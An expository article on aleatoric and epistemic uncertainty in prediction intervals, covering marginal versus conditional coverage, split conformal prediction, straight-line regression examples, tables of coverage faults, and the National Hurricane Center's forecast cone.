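# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in prediction intervals: what each implies for width and coverage

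## Two kinds of uncertainty and what a prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. A forecaster who gives 14 to 22 degrees as a 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's temperature expects intervals made this way to contain the actual temperature nine times in ten. Statisticians call the stated probability the nominal level and write it 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Prediction intervals are common in weather forecasting and medicine, and are increasingly used with machine-learning models, where a single best guess does not show how far off it might be.

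The width of a prediction interval is the distance between its two ends, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Intervals should be wider for harder predictions, but coverage should be the same at every level of difficulty. For example, 90% intervals should contain nine in ten outcomes among both hard and easy cases.

It is easy to confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval for a mean, and a die separates them. Someone who rolls a fair die many times and averages the results can learn the average, 3.5, as precisely as patience allows. After 100 rolls a 95% confidence interval for the average reaches about 0.33 to either side of the estimate, and after 10,000 rolls about 0.03. The next roll gets no easier to predict. A range from 2 to 6 contains it five times in six, or 83% of the time, so the shortest range that reaches 90% is still 1 to 6, whether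 the roller has seen ten rolls or ten million. (That range overshoots, to 100%. On a continuous scale an interval can hit 90% exactly, and what follows assumes such a scale.)

### Randomness and ignorance

The uncertainty that remains after all those rolls of the die is called aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice. It is the spread of outcomes that would remain, given the features in use, even if the forecaster knew the true distribution of outcomes for those features. Features are the recorded facts used to make a prediction, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Usually, x stands for the features of one case and Y for its outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true distribution, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

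*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. The paper also shows that a single probability can hide this difference, because heads gets a probability of one half whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias could be anything. The width of a prediction interval is also a single number, so a wide interval may reflect either noisy outcomes or a forecaster who has seen very little data.

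Epistemic uncertainty has two sources that call for different remedies. One is insufficient data, where there are too few observations to estimate an adequate model form well. The other is misspecification, where the model form cannot match the true distribution however much data it gets. For example, if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, more observations will help estimate the best line more precisely, but that line will still not match the curve.

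Researchers disagree about how much misspecification matters for modern methods. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that it essentially disappears for very flexible learners such as neural networks, leaving limited data as the main epistemic problem. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares the vocabulary of physicists with that of machine-learning researchers, describes a similar tendency in machine-learning work, which usually ties epistemic uncertainty to the parameters of the trained model. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, object that this assumes every relevant feature is available and measured without error, which is false in many applications.

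Their objection leads to a point about definitions that matters throughout: "aleatoric" is relative to the features used. With no features at all, the roll of a die is pure chance. With its starting position and every rotation on record, the same roll becomes a problem in mechanics, and no aleatoric uncertainty is left. For a feature z that affects the outcome but that nobody recorded, Gruber and colleagues give the exact accounting:

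Var(Y | x) = average over z of Var(Y | x, z) + average over z of (mean at x and z − mean at x)²

Both averages run over the values of z that occur together with x. The second term is variation that z would have explained, but it is noise to a forecaster without z. Recording z removes that term from the noise. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so aleatoric uncertainty falls while epistemic uncertainty rises.

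More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right region. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, while the outcome in a second region depends on a hidden fact that has no effect in the first. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it entirely. Researchers also dispute whether anyone can tell aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart in practice, but the definitions and the arithmetic below don't depend on the answer.

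### How both kinds enter the width

Write μ(x) for the true mean outcome at x and μ̂(x) for the forecaster's estimate of it. The error of a prediction is then the sum of two pieces, Y − μ(x) and μ(x) − μ̂(x). The first piece is fresh noise. The second is the error of the estimate, which past data settled before the new outcome arose, so the two pieces are independent and their variances add:

predictive variance at x = expected noise variance at x + variance of the estimated mean at x

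The first term, the aleatoric part, is an expected noise variance because the forecaster may not know the true noise variance either, and then has to average over the values that are plausible given the data. The second term is the epistemic part, which is due to insufficient data.

The simplest example is a forecast without features. A forecaster has n past observations from a normal distribution, knows its standard deviation σ, and predicts the next observation with their average. The noise variance is σ² and the variance of the average is σ²/n, so a correct 90% interval extends 1.645 × σ × √(1 + 1/n) on either side of the average. A forecaster who ignores the estimation error uses 1.645σ instead.

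| Past observations | Correct half-width, in units of σ | Coverage with half-width 1.645σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 1.84 | 85.9% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 88.3% |
| 100 | 1.65 | 89.8% |

The correct width falls as data accumulate and levels off at the width that the noise alone requires. Until then, the interval also has to include the estimation error. Leaving it out reduces coverage a great deal with one observation but hardly at all with a hundred.

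The interval's width depends on the square root of the summed variances, so the widths due to noise and estimation error can't simply be added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the estimate has one of 3, the total standard deviation is 5, because 16 + 9 = 25. Gruber and colleagues likewise observe that in ordinary linear regression, even with the right model form, the prediction interval can't be split into one part for noise and another for estimation error. A much smaller source of uncertainty therefore adds little width. An estimation error a third the size of the noise widens the interval by only about 5%.

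The two-term split assumes that the estimate is right on average, so it leaves out misspecification. Without that assumption, the expected squared error has a third term, the squared bias, where bias is the gap at x between the average estimate and the true mean. Collecting more data does not shrink this term. In principle, an interval built from the other two terms makes no allowance for bias, but in practice the noise estimate includes some of it. For example, a forecaster who fits a straight line to a curve and estimates the noise from the residuals will count the curvature as noise. The intervals will then be too wide where the line is close to the curve and too narrow where it is furthest away.

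### Marginal and conditional coverage

An interval that is too wide in some places and too narrow in others can still be right on average, so the word "coverage" needs splitting too. Marginal coverage is the share of all outcomes that fall inside their intervals, averaged over every kind of case. Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome for cases with given features x. In symbols, the two requirements are:

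marginal: P(Y inside the interval) = 1 − α

conditional: P(Y inside the interval | X = x) = 1 − α, for every x

Here X denotes the features of a randomly chosen case. Marginal coverage is the average of conditional coverage over the population, so the conditional requirement implies the marginal one, but not the reverse. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. She needs conditional coverage, but no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution.

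Suppose half the cases in a population are easy, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3. The forecaster knows this and the true means, so there is no epistemic uncertainty. An interval of ±3.85 for every case contains 90% of outcomes overall, but practically all of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Intervals of ±1.64 for the easy cases and ±4.93 for the hard ones contain 90% of the outcomes in each half. These intervals have flat coverage, which means that coverage is the same for easy and hard predictions and for narrow and wide intervals. They are also shorter on average, at ±3.29.

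Whether ±3.85 is a mistake again depends on whether a recorded feature separates the easy cases from the hard ones. If one does, the constant interval fails conditional coverage. If none does, 90% is the correct coverage given everything the forecaster has, and ±3.85 is the correct interval, although it covers outcomes in one half of the population more often than in the other. Gruber and colleagues derive the more general result that when a feature is missing, prediction intervals can cover too much for some of its values and too little for others, even if the predictions have no bias.

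Difficulty here means how large an error one should expect, given only what is known before the outcome. Grouping cases by their outcomes instead can make even a correct interval look bad. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, consider a standard normal outcome and the interval between its true lower and upper quantiles, which leaves α/2 of the outcomes beyond each end. This interval is exactly right, but its coverage may be zero in a group made up of extreme outcomes, because those are the ones that fall outside it.

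### Coverage and width are independent when coverage is right everywhere

An interval's width is known before the outcome, so cases can legitimately be sorted by it. The central rule, proved in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021), is that if coverage equals 1 − α at every x, then whether an interval contains its outcome is independent of its width.

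The proof is short. Let L be the width. The features determine the interval, so L is a function of X. Now gather all the cases whose intervals have some particular width ℓ. They may have quite different features, but by assumption each has probability 1 − α of falling inside its interval, and an average of numbers that all equal 1 − α is 1 − α, whatever the mix:

P(covered | L = ℓ) = E[ P(covered | X) | L = ℓ ] = E[ 1 − α | L = ℓ ] = 1 − α

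Nothing on the right depends on ℓ. Since an outcome is either inside or outside, that is enough for full independence.

The rule is most useful for detecting errors. If the narrow intervals in a collection contain 80% of their outcomes and the wide ones 95%, then conditional coverage is wrong somewhere. The analyst can conclude this without knowing which features are responsible, because the comparison uses only the width of each interval and not the dozens of features a case may have. Low coverage among narrow intervals means that some of them should have been wider, but the comparison doesn't show why. The forecaster may have underestimated the noise, ignored how little data there was or used the wrong model form.

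The proof could fail at the step from L to X. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) mentions a degenerate method that ignores the data and returns the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 1 − α at every x. But the infinitely wide intervals always contain the outcome and the empty ones never do, so width fully determines coverage. Because a random draw sets the width, the probability given the features is no longer correct once the width is also known.

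The same trouble arises in a milder form when the probability is taken over repeated training samples as well as new cases. If a forecaster estimates the noise from each sample, samples that happen to show less noise produce narrower intervals, which are less likely to contain the next outcome, even where the formula gives exactly 90% coverage over all samples. The proof applies without this problem once the rule that turns features into intervals is fixed, or when the width does not depend on the training outcomes, as in a regression whose noise level the forecaster already knows.

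The converse of the rule is false, because coverage can be independent of width and still be badly uneven across x. If every interval has the same width, sorting by width yields a single group, whose coverage is just the marginal coverage. The ±3.85 interval therefore passes this test while missing one in five hard cases. Braun and colleagues raise this objection to checks that group cases by interval size, and add that low dependence between size and coverage does not prove conditional coverage. The problem can also arise when widths vary, since among cases with the same width, the excess coverage of some can make up for the shortfall of others. So failing the test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing is weaker evidence that coverage is even across x, and almost no evidence when the widths barely differ.

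### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, a popular method, produces such constant-width intervals in its basic form. It sets their width from errors on held-out data so as to guarantee marginal coverage. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it, the method divides the data in two, fits any model to the first part, computes the absolute error of the model's prediction for each case in the second part, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. With m held-out cases, the half-width for every new prediction is the error in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. For a 90% interval and 99 held-out cases, this is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee depends only on how the errors rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places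 in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. This holds for any distribution and however poor the model, since a poor model's large errors make the intervals wide.

Because the model was not fitted to the held-out cases, its errors on them include noise, estimation error and any bias from misspecification. The half-width therefore allows for both kinds of uncertainty without requiring an estimate of either. But it does so only on average, because every case gets the same half-width even though some need much wider intervals than others. In the population of easy and hard cases, with enough held-out data, the half-width would approach about 3.85.

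The 90% is also an average over all the held-out sets that the forecaster might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when cases are independent and errors have no ties, the true coverage for one particular set follows a Beta distribution around the nominal level, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/(m + 2)). At the 90% level, that is about 3 percentage points with 99 held-out cases and 1 point with 999. A forecaster who calibrates on 99 cases and ends up with 87% coverage has had ordinary bad luck. A larger held-out set would mostly correct that shortfall, but it would not help the hard cases, which are covered only 80% of the time.

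## A straight-line regression with known noise

For a straight line fitted to data with normal noise, a textbook formula gives the correct width of the prediction interval at every x. The formula has separate terms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so we can make one term wrong at a time and calculate how coverage changes.

Suppose that outcomes follow Y = β₀ + β₁x + noise, and that the noise is normal with the same standard deviation σ at every x. A forecaster has n past pairs of x and Y and fits the line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Call its height at x ŷ(x). If the forecaster knows σ, the 90% prediction interval is

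ŷ(x) ± 1.645 × σ × √(1 + h), where h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx

Here x̄ is the average of the past x values and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The interval is based on the variance σ²(1 + h). *Lecture 9* (2015), from a Carnegie Mellon University regression course, derives this as a sum of two variances. The 1 comes from the new outcome's noise around the true line, which is aleatoric, and the h comes from uncertainty about where that line runs, which is epistemic. h has two terms because a fitted line can be wrong in height and in slope. Its height at x̄ has variance σ²/n, and an error there moves the whole line up or down. Its slope has variance σ²/Sxx, and an error there tilts the line around x̄, so the resulting prediction error grows as x gets further from x̄.

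Among the past data, only the x values affect h. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, point out that the variance of a linear prediction therefore changes with x even when the noise is the same everywhere. This pattern comes from fitting a line. The noise variance σ² multiplies both the 1 and the h, so less noisy measurements would reduce both the aleatoric and epistemic parts, whereas more observations reduce only h.

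For example, if σ = 1 and the ten past observations are at x = 1, 2, …, 10, then x̄ = 5.5 and Sxx = 82.5.

| x | h | Correct 90% half-width | Coverage if the forecaster leaves out h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (middle of the data) | 0.10 | 1.73 | 88.3% |
| 10 (edge of the data) | 0.35 | 1.91 | 84.4% |
| 14.1 (outside the data) | 1.00 | 2.33 | 75.5% |

Leaving out h lowers coverage by less than 2 percentage points in the middle of the data and by almost 15 where h reaches 1. An average over test cases that mostly lie near the middle would hardly show the problem. The last row also assumes that the line stays straight beyond x = 10, which cannot be checked against the ten observations. For this reason, textbooks restrict the formula to the range of the data.

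### What the formula needs

One of those textbooks, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, applies the formula to deaths from skin cancer at different latitudes. For a single location at 40 degrees north, the 95% interval runs from about 111 to 189 deaths per 10 million people. The formula's conditions are that the true relationship is a line and that the errors are independent and normal with equal variances. According to the page, the prediction interval depends strongly on normality, while the confidence interval for the mean, which has the same formula without the 1, does not. This is because the fitted line averages over many errors, and averages tend towards a normal distribution even when the single errors are far from normal. A new outcome contains just one error, and more data won't change the shape of that error's distribution.

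In practice the forecaster also has to estimate σ, usually as the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2. The multiplier then comes from a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. With ten observations it is 1.860 instead of 1.645, so the interval is 13% wider for the same estimate of σ. Using 1.645 anyway gives 86% coverage, even with h in the formula. The extra width comes from not knowing the noise level, so it is also epistemic, and h does not account for all of the epistemic uncertainty. As n grows, the t multiplier approaches 1.645 and h approaches zero.

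### Coverage for one fitted line

The 90% is the coverage averaged over repetitions in which each prediction uses a new sample of past outcomes and a newly fitted line. Forecasters mostly fit one line and use it many times, and the intervals from that one line have exactly 90% coverage only by chance at any given input.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, give the formula for one fitted interval with normal noise:

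coverage at x = Φ((upper end − μ(x))/σ) − Φ((lower end − μ(x))/σ)

where μ(x) is the true mean, as before, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take σ = 1 and a 90% interval that allows only for noise, with a half-width of 1.645. If the fitted line is too high by 1 at some x, the interval reaches 2.645 above the true mean but only 0.645 below it. Its coverage there is Φ(2.645) − Φ(−0.645), or about 74%.

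The full interval, which includes h, is wider and has better coverage, but its coverage still depends on how the fit turned out. In the example with ten observations and known σ, the fitted line's standard error is 0.32 at x = 5.5 and 1 at x = 14.1.

| Error of the fitted line at x | Coverage at x = 5.5 | Coverage at x = 14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% |
| 1 standard error | 90% | 91% |
| 2 standard errors | 85% | 63% |

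Both columns average exactly 90% over all the lines the forecaster might have fitted. Coverage varies much more from line to line where h is large, because estimation error makes up more of the width there.

Testing the same fitted line on more outcomes measures its coverage more precisely but does not bring that coverage to 95%. The Carnegie Mellon University notes show this with simulated lines fitted to 42 evenly spaced points, each used to predict 1,000 new outcomes near the centre with a 95% interval. Refitting before every prediction brings the running coverage to 95%, whereas the coverage of a single fit settles close to 95% but not exactly there. At the centre of 42 points the line's position is estimated precisely, so most of the discrepancy comes from the estimate of σ. With 40 degrees of freedom, that estimate is typically off by about 11%. If it is 11% too low, coverage is about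 93%, and if it is 11% too high, about 98%.

A fitted line's errors at different values of x are also correlated. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a line that must pass through the origin, so only its slope is uncertain. If the 95% confidence interval for the slope contains the true slope, the resulting band contains the true line at every x; otherwise, it contains the true line only at the origin. Counting how often the band contains the true mean across nonzero values of x would therefore give either 100% or 0%, even though the method is perfectly calibrated. The effect is weaker for prediction intervals because each new outcome has independent noise.

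With σ known, the earlier rule that coverage should not change with width holds exactly for coverage averaged over fitted lines. It need not hold for a single line, even when the forecaster has made no mistake. In the example, a line that happens to be exactly right has 92% coverage at x = 5.5 and 98% at x = 14.1, so the intervals at 14.1, which are wider, look too wide. A line that is right at 5.5 but has a slope two standard errors off has 92% coverage at 5.5 and 67% at 14.1, so the intervals at 14.1 look too narrow.

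How far one fit's coverage can be from the nominal level depends on the method. For the straight line, *Lecture 9* notes that coverage gets closer to the nominal level as n grows. For methods that assume nothing about the distribution, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes a worst case in which a non-negligible share of training sets give 0% coverage, even though the average over training sets stays at the nominal level.

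### Four faults and the patterns they leave

The faults below are large enough to matter in any single fit. Each involves two groups of cases, equal in size, with normally distributed noise, and all the intervals are meant to contain 90% of outcomes.

The most obvious fault is a constant width when the noise varies, as with the earlier ±3.85 interval, which is right on average but too wide for the easy cases and too narrow for the hard ones. Sluijterman and colleagues show how this can mislead a comparison of methods. They simulated data whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 + x² and fitted neural networks with two methods that assume constant noise: the bootstrap, which refits the network to resampled data, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off. The bootstrap looked slightly better on overall coverage, as its 90% intervals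 contained 86% of test outcomes and dropout's contained 83%. Dropout did better when coverage was computed separately at each x over 100 repetitions, typically missing 90% by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the bootstrap.

Widths can also vary in the right direction but by too little. Suppose the forecaster estimates the two standard deviations as 1.5 and 2.5 when they are really 1 and 3. The half-widths are then 2.47 and 4.11, and coverage is 99% in the easy group and 83% in the hard one. Average coverage is 91%, so the average again doesn't reveal the problem. But here the widths differ, so sorting the intervals by width shows that coverage falls as they get wider. A model too rigid to follow the changes in noise would produce this pattern, and so would a method that pulls noise estimates towards their common average because it has few observations for each.

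The opposite happens when the widths vary but the noise does not. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 in every case, but the forecaster estimates it as 0.7 for half the cases and 1.3 for the other half. An estimate from about seven observations is typically off by this much. The narrow intervals then have 75% coverage and the wide ones 97%. Because every case is equally noisy, sorting by width only sorts the cases by estimation error.

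In this example the errors in the two directions don't cancel, and average coverage is 86%. The t multiplier is meant to correct this kind of loss. Raising the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.89 would restore the average to 90%, but the narrow intervals would still cover only 81% of the time and the wide ones 99%.

The last fault is in the centre of the intervals. Suppose the forecaster knows the standard deviations are 1 and 3 but predicts every mean too low by 1. With a half-width of 1.645σ, coverage is 74% in the easy group and 88% in the hard group, because the error is a full standard deviation in the easy group but only a third of one in the hard group. If an analyst notices the low total coverage and widens all the intervals to a half-width of about 2σ, the total rises close to 90%, but coverage is still uneven, at 84% in the easy group and 94% in the hard group.

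| Fault | Half-widths | Coverage, easy or narrow | Coverage, hard or wide | As width grows, coverage | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 1 and 3) | 1.64 and 4.93 | 90% | 90% | stays flat | |
| Constant width (σ = 1 and 3) | 3.85 for all | almost 100% | 80% | cannot be compared | model assumes constant noise |
| Widths react too weakly (σ = 1 and 3, estimated as 1.5 and 2.5) | 2.47 and 4.11 | 99% | 83% | falls | rigid noise model, or few data and estimates pulled towards their average |
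| Noisy widths (σ = 1, estimated as 0.7 or 1.3) | 1.15 and 2.14 | 75% | 97% | rises | few data behind each noise estimate |
| Constant error of 1 in the mean (σ = 1 and 3) | 2 and 6 | 84% | 94% | rises | wrong model for the mean, or an unlucky fit |

Noisy widths and a constant error in the mean both make coverage rise with width. Noisy widths usually come from too little data, and a lasting error in the mean usually comes from a wrong model, so the increase in coverage does not identify the cause. The size of the increase does not identify it either. With four times as many observations behind each noise estimate, the typical error falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the noisy widths give coverage of 84% and 94%, the same as the constant error in the mean.

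The side on which the misses fall distinguishes biased predictions from noisy widths. If every prediction is too low by 1, nearly all the outcomes outside the narrow intervals lie above them. With noisy widths, the misses are split evenly between the two sides. Physicists make the same comparison more formally by dividing each error by its stated standard deviation and checking that the results average zero. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, recommend such bias tests alongside coverage tests because a method can pass either one and fail the other.

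However, a one-sided error does not prove that the model form is wrong. A line fitted to a few points may be too low everywhere because those points happened to be low, and the error in that one fit is then exactly the constant error in the table. Distinguishing chance from a wrong model requires more data.

### Refitting on growing samples

The follow-up test is to fit the same model form to larger and larger samples and track the gap in coverage between groups. The gap suggests insufficient data if it closes and misspecification if it persists. In Haußmann and colleagues' terms, this is because more data brings the fitted model closer to the best model of its form but does not bring that best model closer to the truth.

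*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that, in linear regression, the error from starting with wrong assumptions about the average coefficients shrinks quickly as data arrive, but the error from leaving a relevant feature out of the model remains however long the learner trains.

Fitting a straight line to a curve illustrates the second kind of behaviour. Suppose the truth is Y = 3x² + noise with σ = 1, and x is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1, which is 1 too high in the middle and 2 too low at both ends. With unlimited data, the forecaster counts the curvature as noise and estimates σ as about 1.34 instead of 1, so the 90% half-width is 2.21 everywhere. Coverage is 89% in the middle, 97% where the line crosses the curve, and 58% at the ends. The average over all x is almost exactly 90%. Haußmann and colleagues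 warn that correct coverage does not show that a model is correct, and in this example the average coverage is correct even though the model fits a straight line to a curve.

The next table shows this example as the sample grows, alongside the two faults that look alike. For the curve, the smallest sample has ten evenly spaced observations, and the figures are averages over repeated fits. For the noisy widths, the smallest sample has about seven observations per noise estimate. The error in the mean remains however large the sample is.

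| Size of training sample | Noisy widths: narrow / wide | Lasting error in the mean: narrow / wide | Line fitted to a curve: middle / ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 75% / 97% | 84% / 94% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 times larger | 84% / 94% | 84% / 94% | 90% / 68% |
| 16 times larger | 87% / 92% | 84% / 94% | 89% / 61% |
| Unlimited | 90% / 90% | 84% / 94% | 89% / 58% |

Each fourfold increase in data roughly halves the gap caused by noisy widths. The gap caused by lasting error in the mean does not shrink, and for the curve it grows from 6 points to 31. With ten observations, the interval at the ends has a half-width of about 3.4, because h and the t multiplier are both large and the estimate of σ includes a lot of curvature. This is wide enough to make up for most of the line's error. More data remove this extra width but not the error, so the intervals narrow around the wrong centre.

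The Carnegie Mellon University notes include a similar example with real data, a regression of deaths in Chicago on temperature. With thousands of observations, the confidence band around the fitted line is very narrow and widens only slightly at extreme temperatures. At high temperatures, the band excludes the estimate from a flexible curve fitted to the same data. According to the notes, this suggests that the line is systematically wrong there.

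Bayesian methods, which express epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over a model's parameters, have the same weakness. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that when the model is misspecified, the standard distribution concentrates on a single "least bad" parameter value as the amount of data grows. The paper tests for misspecification by measuring how much this distribution differs from an alternative that stays spread out when the model is wrong. In its simulated regressions, the test's power increased with sample size and decreased with the number of parameters.

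Not everyone counts this persistent error as epistemic. According to *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022), the most common definition of epistemic uncertainty includes only the distance to the best model of the chosen form. Under that definition, the forecaster with the straight line has almost no epistemic uncertainty at large n, even though the forecaster's intervals miss 42% of the outcomes at the ends.

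### What the growing-sample test can miss

Whether an analyst can conclude that "the gap persists" depends on how far the sample can grow. Few analysts can collect 16 times more data, so in practice they fit the model to a sixteenth of what they have, then to a quarter, then to all of it. They can repeat the smaller fits on different subsets and average the results to reduce chance variation, but there is only one fit to the full data. The test data are noisy too. With 100 test cases in each group, a difference between 84% and 94% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so chance can make a real gap seem to close or produce a gap where none exists. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) recounts that physicists in 2003 reported a new particle, a pentaquark, at 4.6 standard errors from what chance would produce, and that the result failed to replicate.

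A closing gap can show that a model is good only if the forecaster keeps the model's form fixed. A method that adds flexibility as data accumulate, for instance by moving from a line to a polynomial, also removes misspecification, so its gap would close even if the original line was wrong.

Some of the error from a wrong model also shrinks as the sample grows. Nodet and George split the error of a fitted line into a random part, due to noise in the outcomes, and a misspecification part, due to which x values the sample happens to contain. If the true relationship is a curve, a sample with many points at the right-hand end produces a steeper line than one with points spread evenly. These changes in slope add variance that the usual h leaves out, and they fade as the sample grows. Only the distance between the best line and the curve remains. So a gap that shrinks and then levels off may come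 from misspecification alone, and the level it settles at is more informative than the early decline.

A persistent gap may also arise because the test cases come from different conditions than the training data, which Haußmann and colleagues class separately from model bias. Errors from faulty measurements can persist too. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note that physicists later traced the result to faulty equipment in the timing system. Taking more data with the same equipment would have repeated the error.

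The choice of groups can hide a persistent error. In the curve example, all the intervals have nearly the same width once n is large, so sorting by width doesn't reveal the error, and the analyst has to think of sorting by x. Even sorting by x can fail if the training points lie at only two values of x. A straight line can match the means at two points exactly, whatever the true relationship is, so neither the residuals nor test cases at those points would show any curvature. Yet to estimate a line as precisely as possible, a forecaster should put half of the observations at each end of the range. With ten observations between 1 and 10, this would reduce h at the edges from 0.35 to 0.20.

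Errors can also offset each other within a group. Coverage falls with width when widths react too weakly and rises with width when they are noisy, so a forecaster with both faults may see no change. As the sample grows, the noise in the widths fades and a coverage gap may appear. A forecaster who runs the growing-sample test only after finding a gap would miss this problem.

Finally, an unrecorded feature can cause uneven coverage that no amount of data will reveal. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues make the broader point that a model can reproduce the distribution of the data through the wrong process and pass every available test of fit. This does not harm a prediction interval as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but if the mix of cases changes, coverage that was right at every x can become wrong.

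## The hurricane forecast cone, which is equally wide for every storm

When a hurricane threatens land, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a map of the storm's forecast path with a widening cone around it. The cone is the two-dimensional counterpart of a prediction interval, with a nominal two-thirds probability of containing the storm's centre. At a given lead time (the number of hours ahead), the cone is equally wide for every storm in the same ocean basin, whether forecasters expect the path to be easy or hard to predict.

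According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026), the agency bases the cone on the errors in its official forecasts from the previous five years, measured as the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions. For each lead time, it finds the radius that contains two-thirds of these errors and draws a circle of that radius around the storm's position in the new forecast. The cone is the area the circles sweep out.

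| Lead time | Atlantic radius in 2026 (nautical miles) | Eastern and central North Pacific radius in 2026 (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 25 | 25 |
| 24 hours | 39 | 37 |
| 48 hours | 62 | 56 |
| 72 hours | 95 | 78 |
| 96 hours | 134 | 106 |
| 120 hours | 200 | 138 |

A nautical mile is 1.85 km, so the Atlantic circle for five days ahead is about 740 km across. The radii change once a year, when a new season replaces the oldest one in the sample. The Atlantic radius at 120 hours is 13 nautical miles smaller in 2026 than in 2025, according to the National Hurricane Center's (2026) list of changes. A single season would be too erratic a basis for the radii because forecast errors depend on where storms travel. Errors are small in years when most storms move through the low-latitude trade winds, and larger when many forecasts concern the westerly winds further north, according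 to the center's verification page (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

The method works much like split conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. But according to *Track forecast* (Conroy, Titley and colleagues, 2023), track errors in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2016, mainly because of better models, more satellite observations and the use of ensembles. Much of the error that looked random in 1990 therefore came from a lack of knowledge or measurements. Some error will remain because small errors in the starting conditions grow chaotically, and progress at short lead times has already slowed.

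### Why the average hides the hard storms

A storm that the trade winds carry steadily westward gets the same circle as a storm about to turn north. As with the earlier ±3.85 interval, the overall share of storms that stay inside the circle can be right even if steady storms nearly always stay inside and turning storms often leave.

Sorting forecasts by width can't reveal this at any one lead time, because all the Atlantic circles at that lead time are the same size. Pooling the lead times gives radii from 25 to 200 nautical miles, but the agency has set each radius to hold two-thirds of the errors at its own lead time. Coverage should therefore be about two-thirds at every width, and the cone would pass the test however much the storms differed.

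Large errors don't identify the hard storms either, since difficulty has to be judged beforehand. In 2022 Hurricane Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official forecast had pointed to Tampa Bay (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*). To show that Ian's cone should have been wider, one would also need a sign of difficulty that forecasters could see at the time. The most studied sign is disagreement among forecast models.

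### Predicting the size of the error

Goerss (2007), in *Prediction of Consensus Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Error*, tested whether such signs could predict the error of a consensus forecast, the average track of up to five weather models. The data came from the Atlantic seasons of 2001 to 2003. The main predictor was the spread of the models, their average distance from the consensus. Its correlation with the error was 0.28 at 48 hours and 0.63 at 96 hours. Weak storms had larger errors than strong ones, and at 120 hours errors varied far more for storms that started north of 25 degrees latitude. Almost all the very large errors among those northern storms came from wrong forecasts of recurvature, the turn that takes a westward-moving storm north and then east.

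A linear regression on these predictors explained just over 15% of the variance in error at 48 hours and nearly 50% at 120 hours. The second figure is better than it sounds, because even a forecaster who knew each storm's expected error exactly could not predict the actual error. If the expected error varied between storms with a standard deviation of half its mean, and position errors were normal and equally spread in all directions, knowing the expected error would explain only 42% of the variance.

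Goerss set each circle's radius by adding a constant to the predicted error, from 15 nautical miles at 24 hours to 75 at 120 hours. The 120-hour radii ranged from about 125 to 1,175 nautical miles, while the fixed circle used at the time had a radius of 374. Average coverage was nearly the same, at 72–74% for the varying circles around the consensus forecasts and 67–71% for the fixed circles around the official forecasts. When Goerss fitted the equations to data from 2001 and 2002 and applied them to 2003, the varying circles' coverage was 68–83%, depending on the lead time.

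The predicted 120-hour radius differed widely between two storms in September 2003. For Hurricane Isabel the models agreed closely, the radius was about 150 nautical miles, and the storm ended up just inside it. For Hurricane Kate one model was more than 1,000 nautical miles from the consensus. The radius was about 800 nautical miles, and the storm ended up inside it, about 600 from the forecast position. A radius of 374 nautical miles for both forecasts would have easily contained Isabel but missed Kate.

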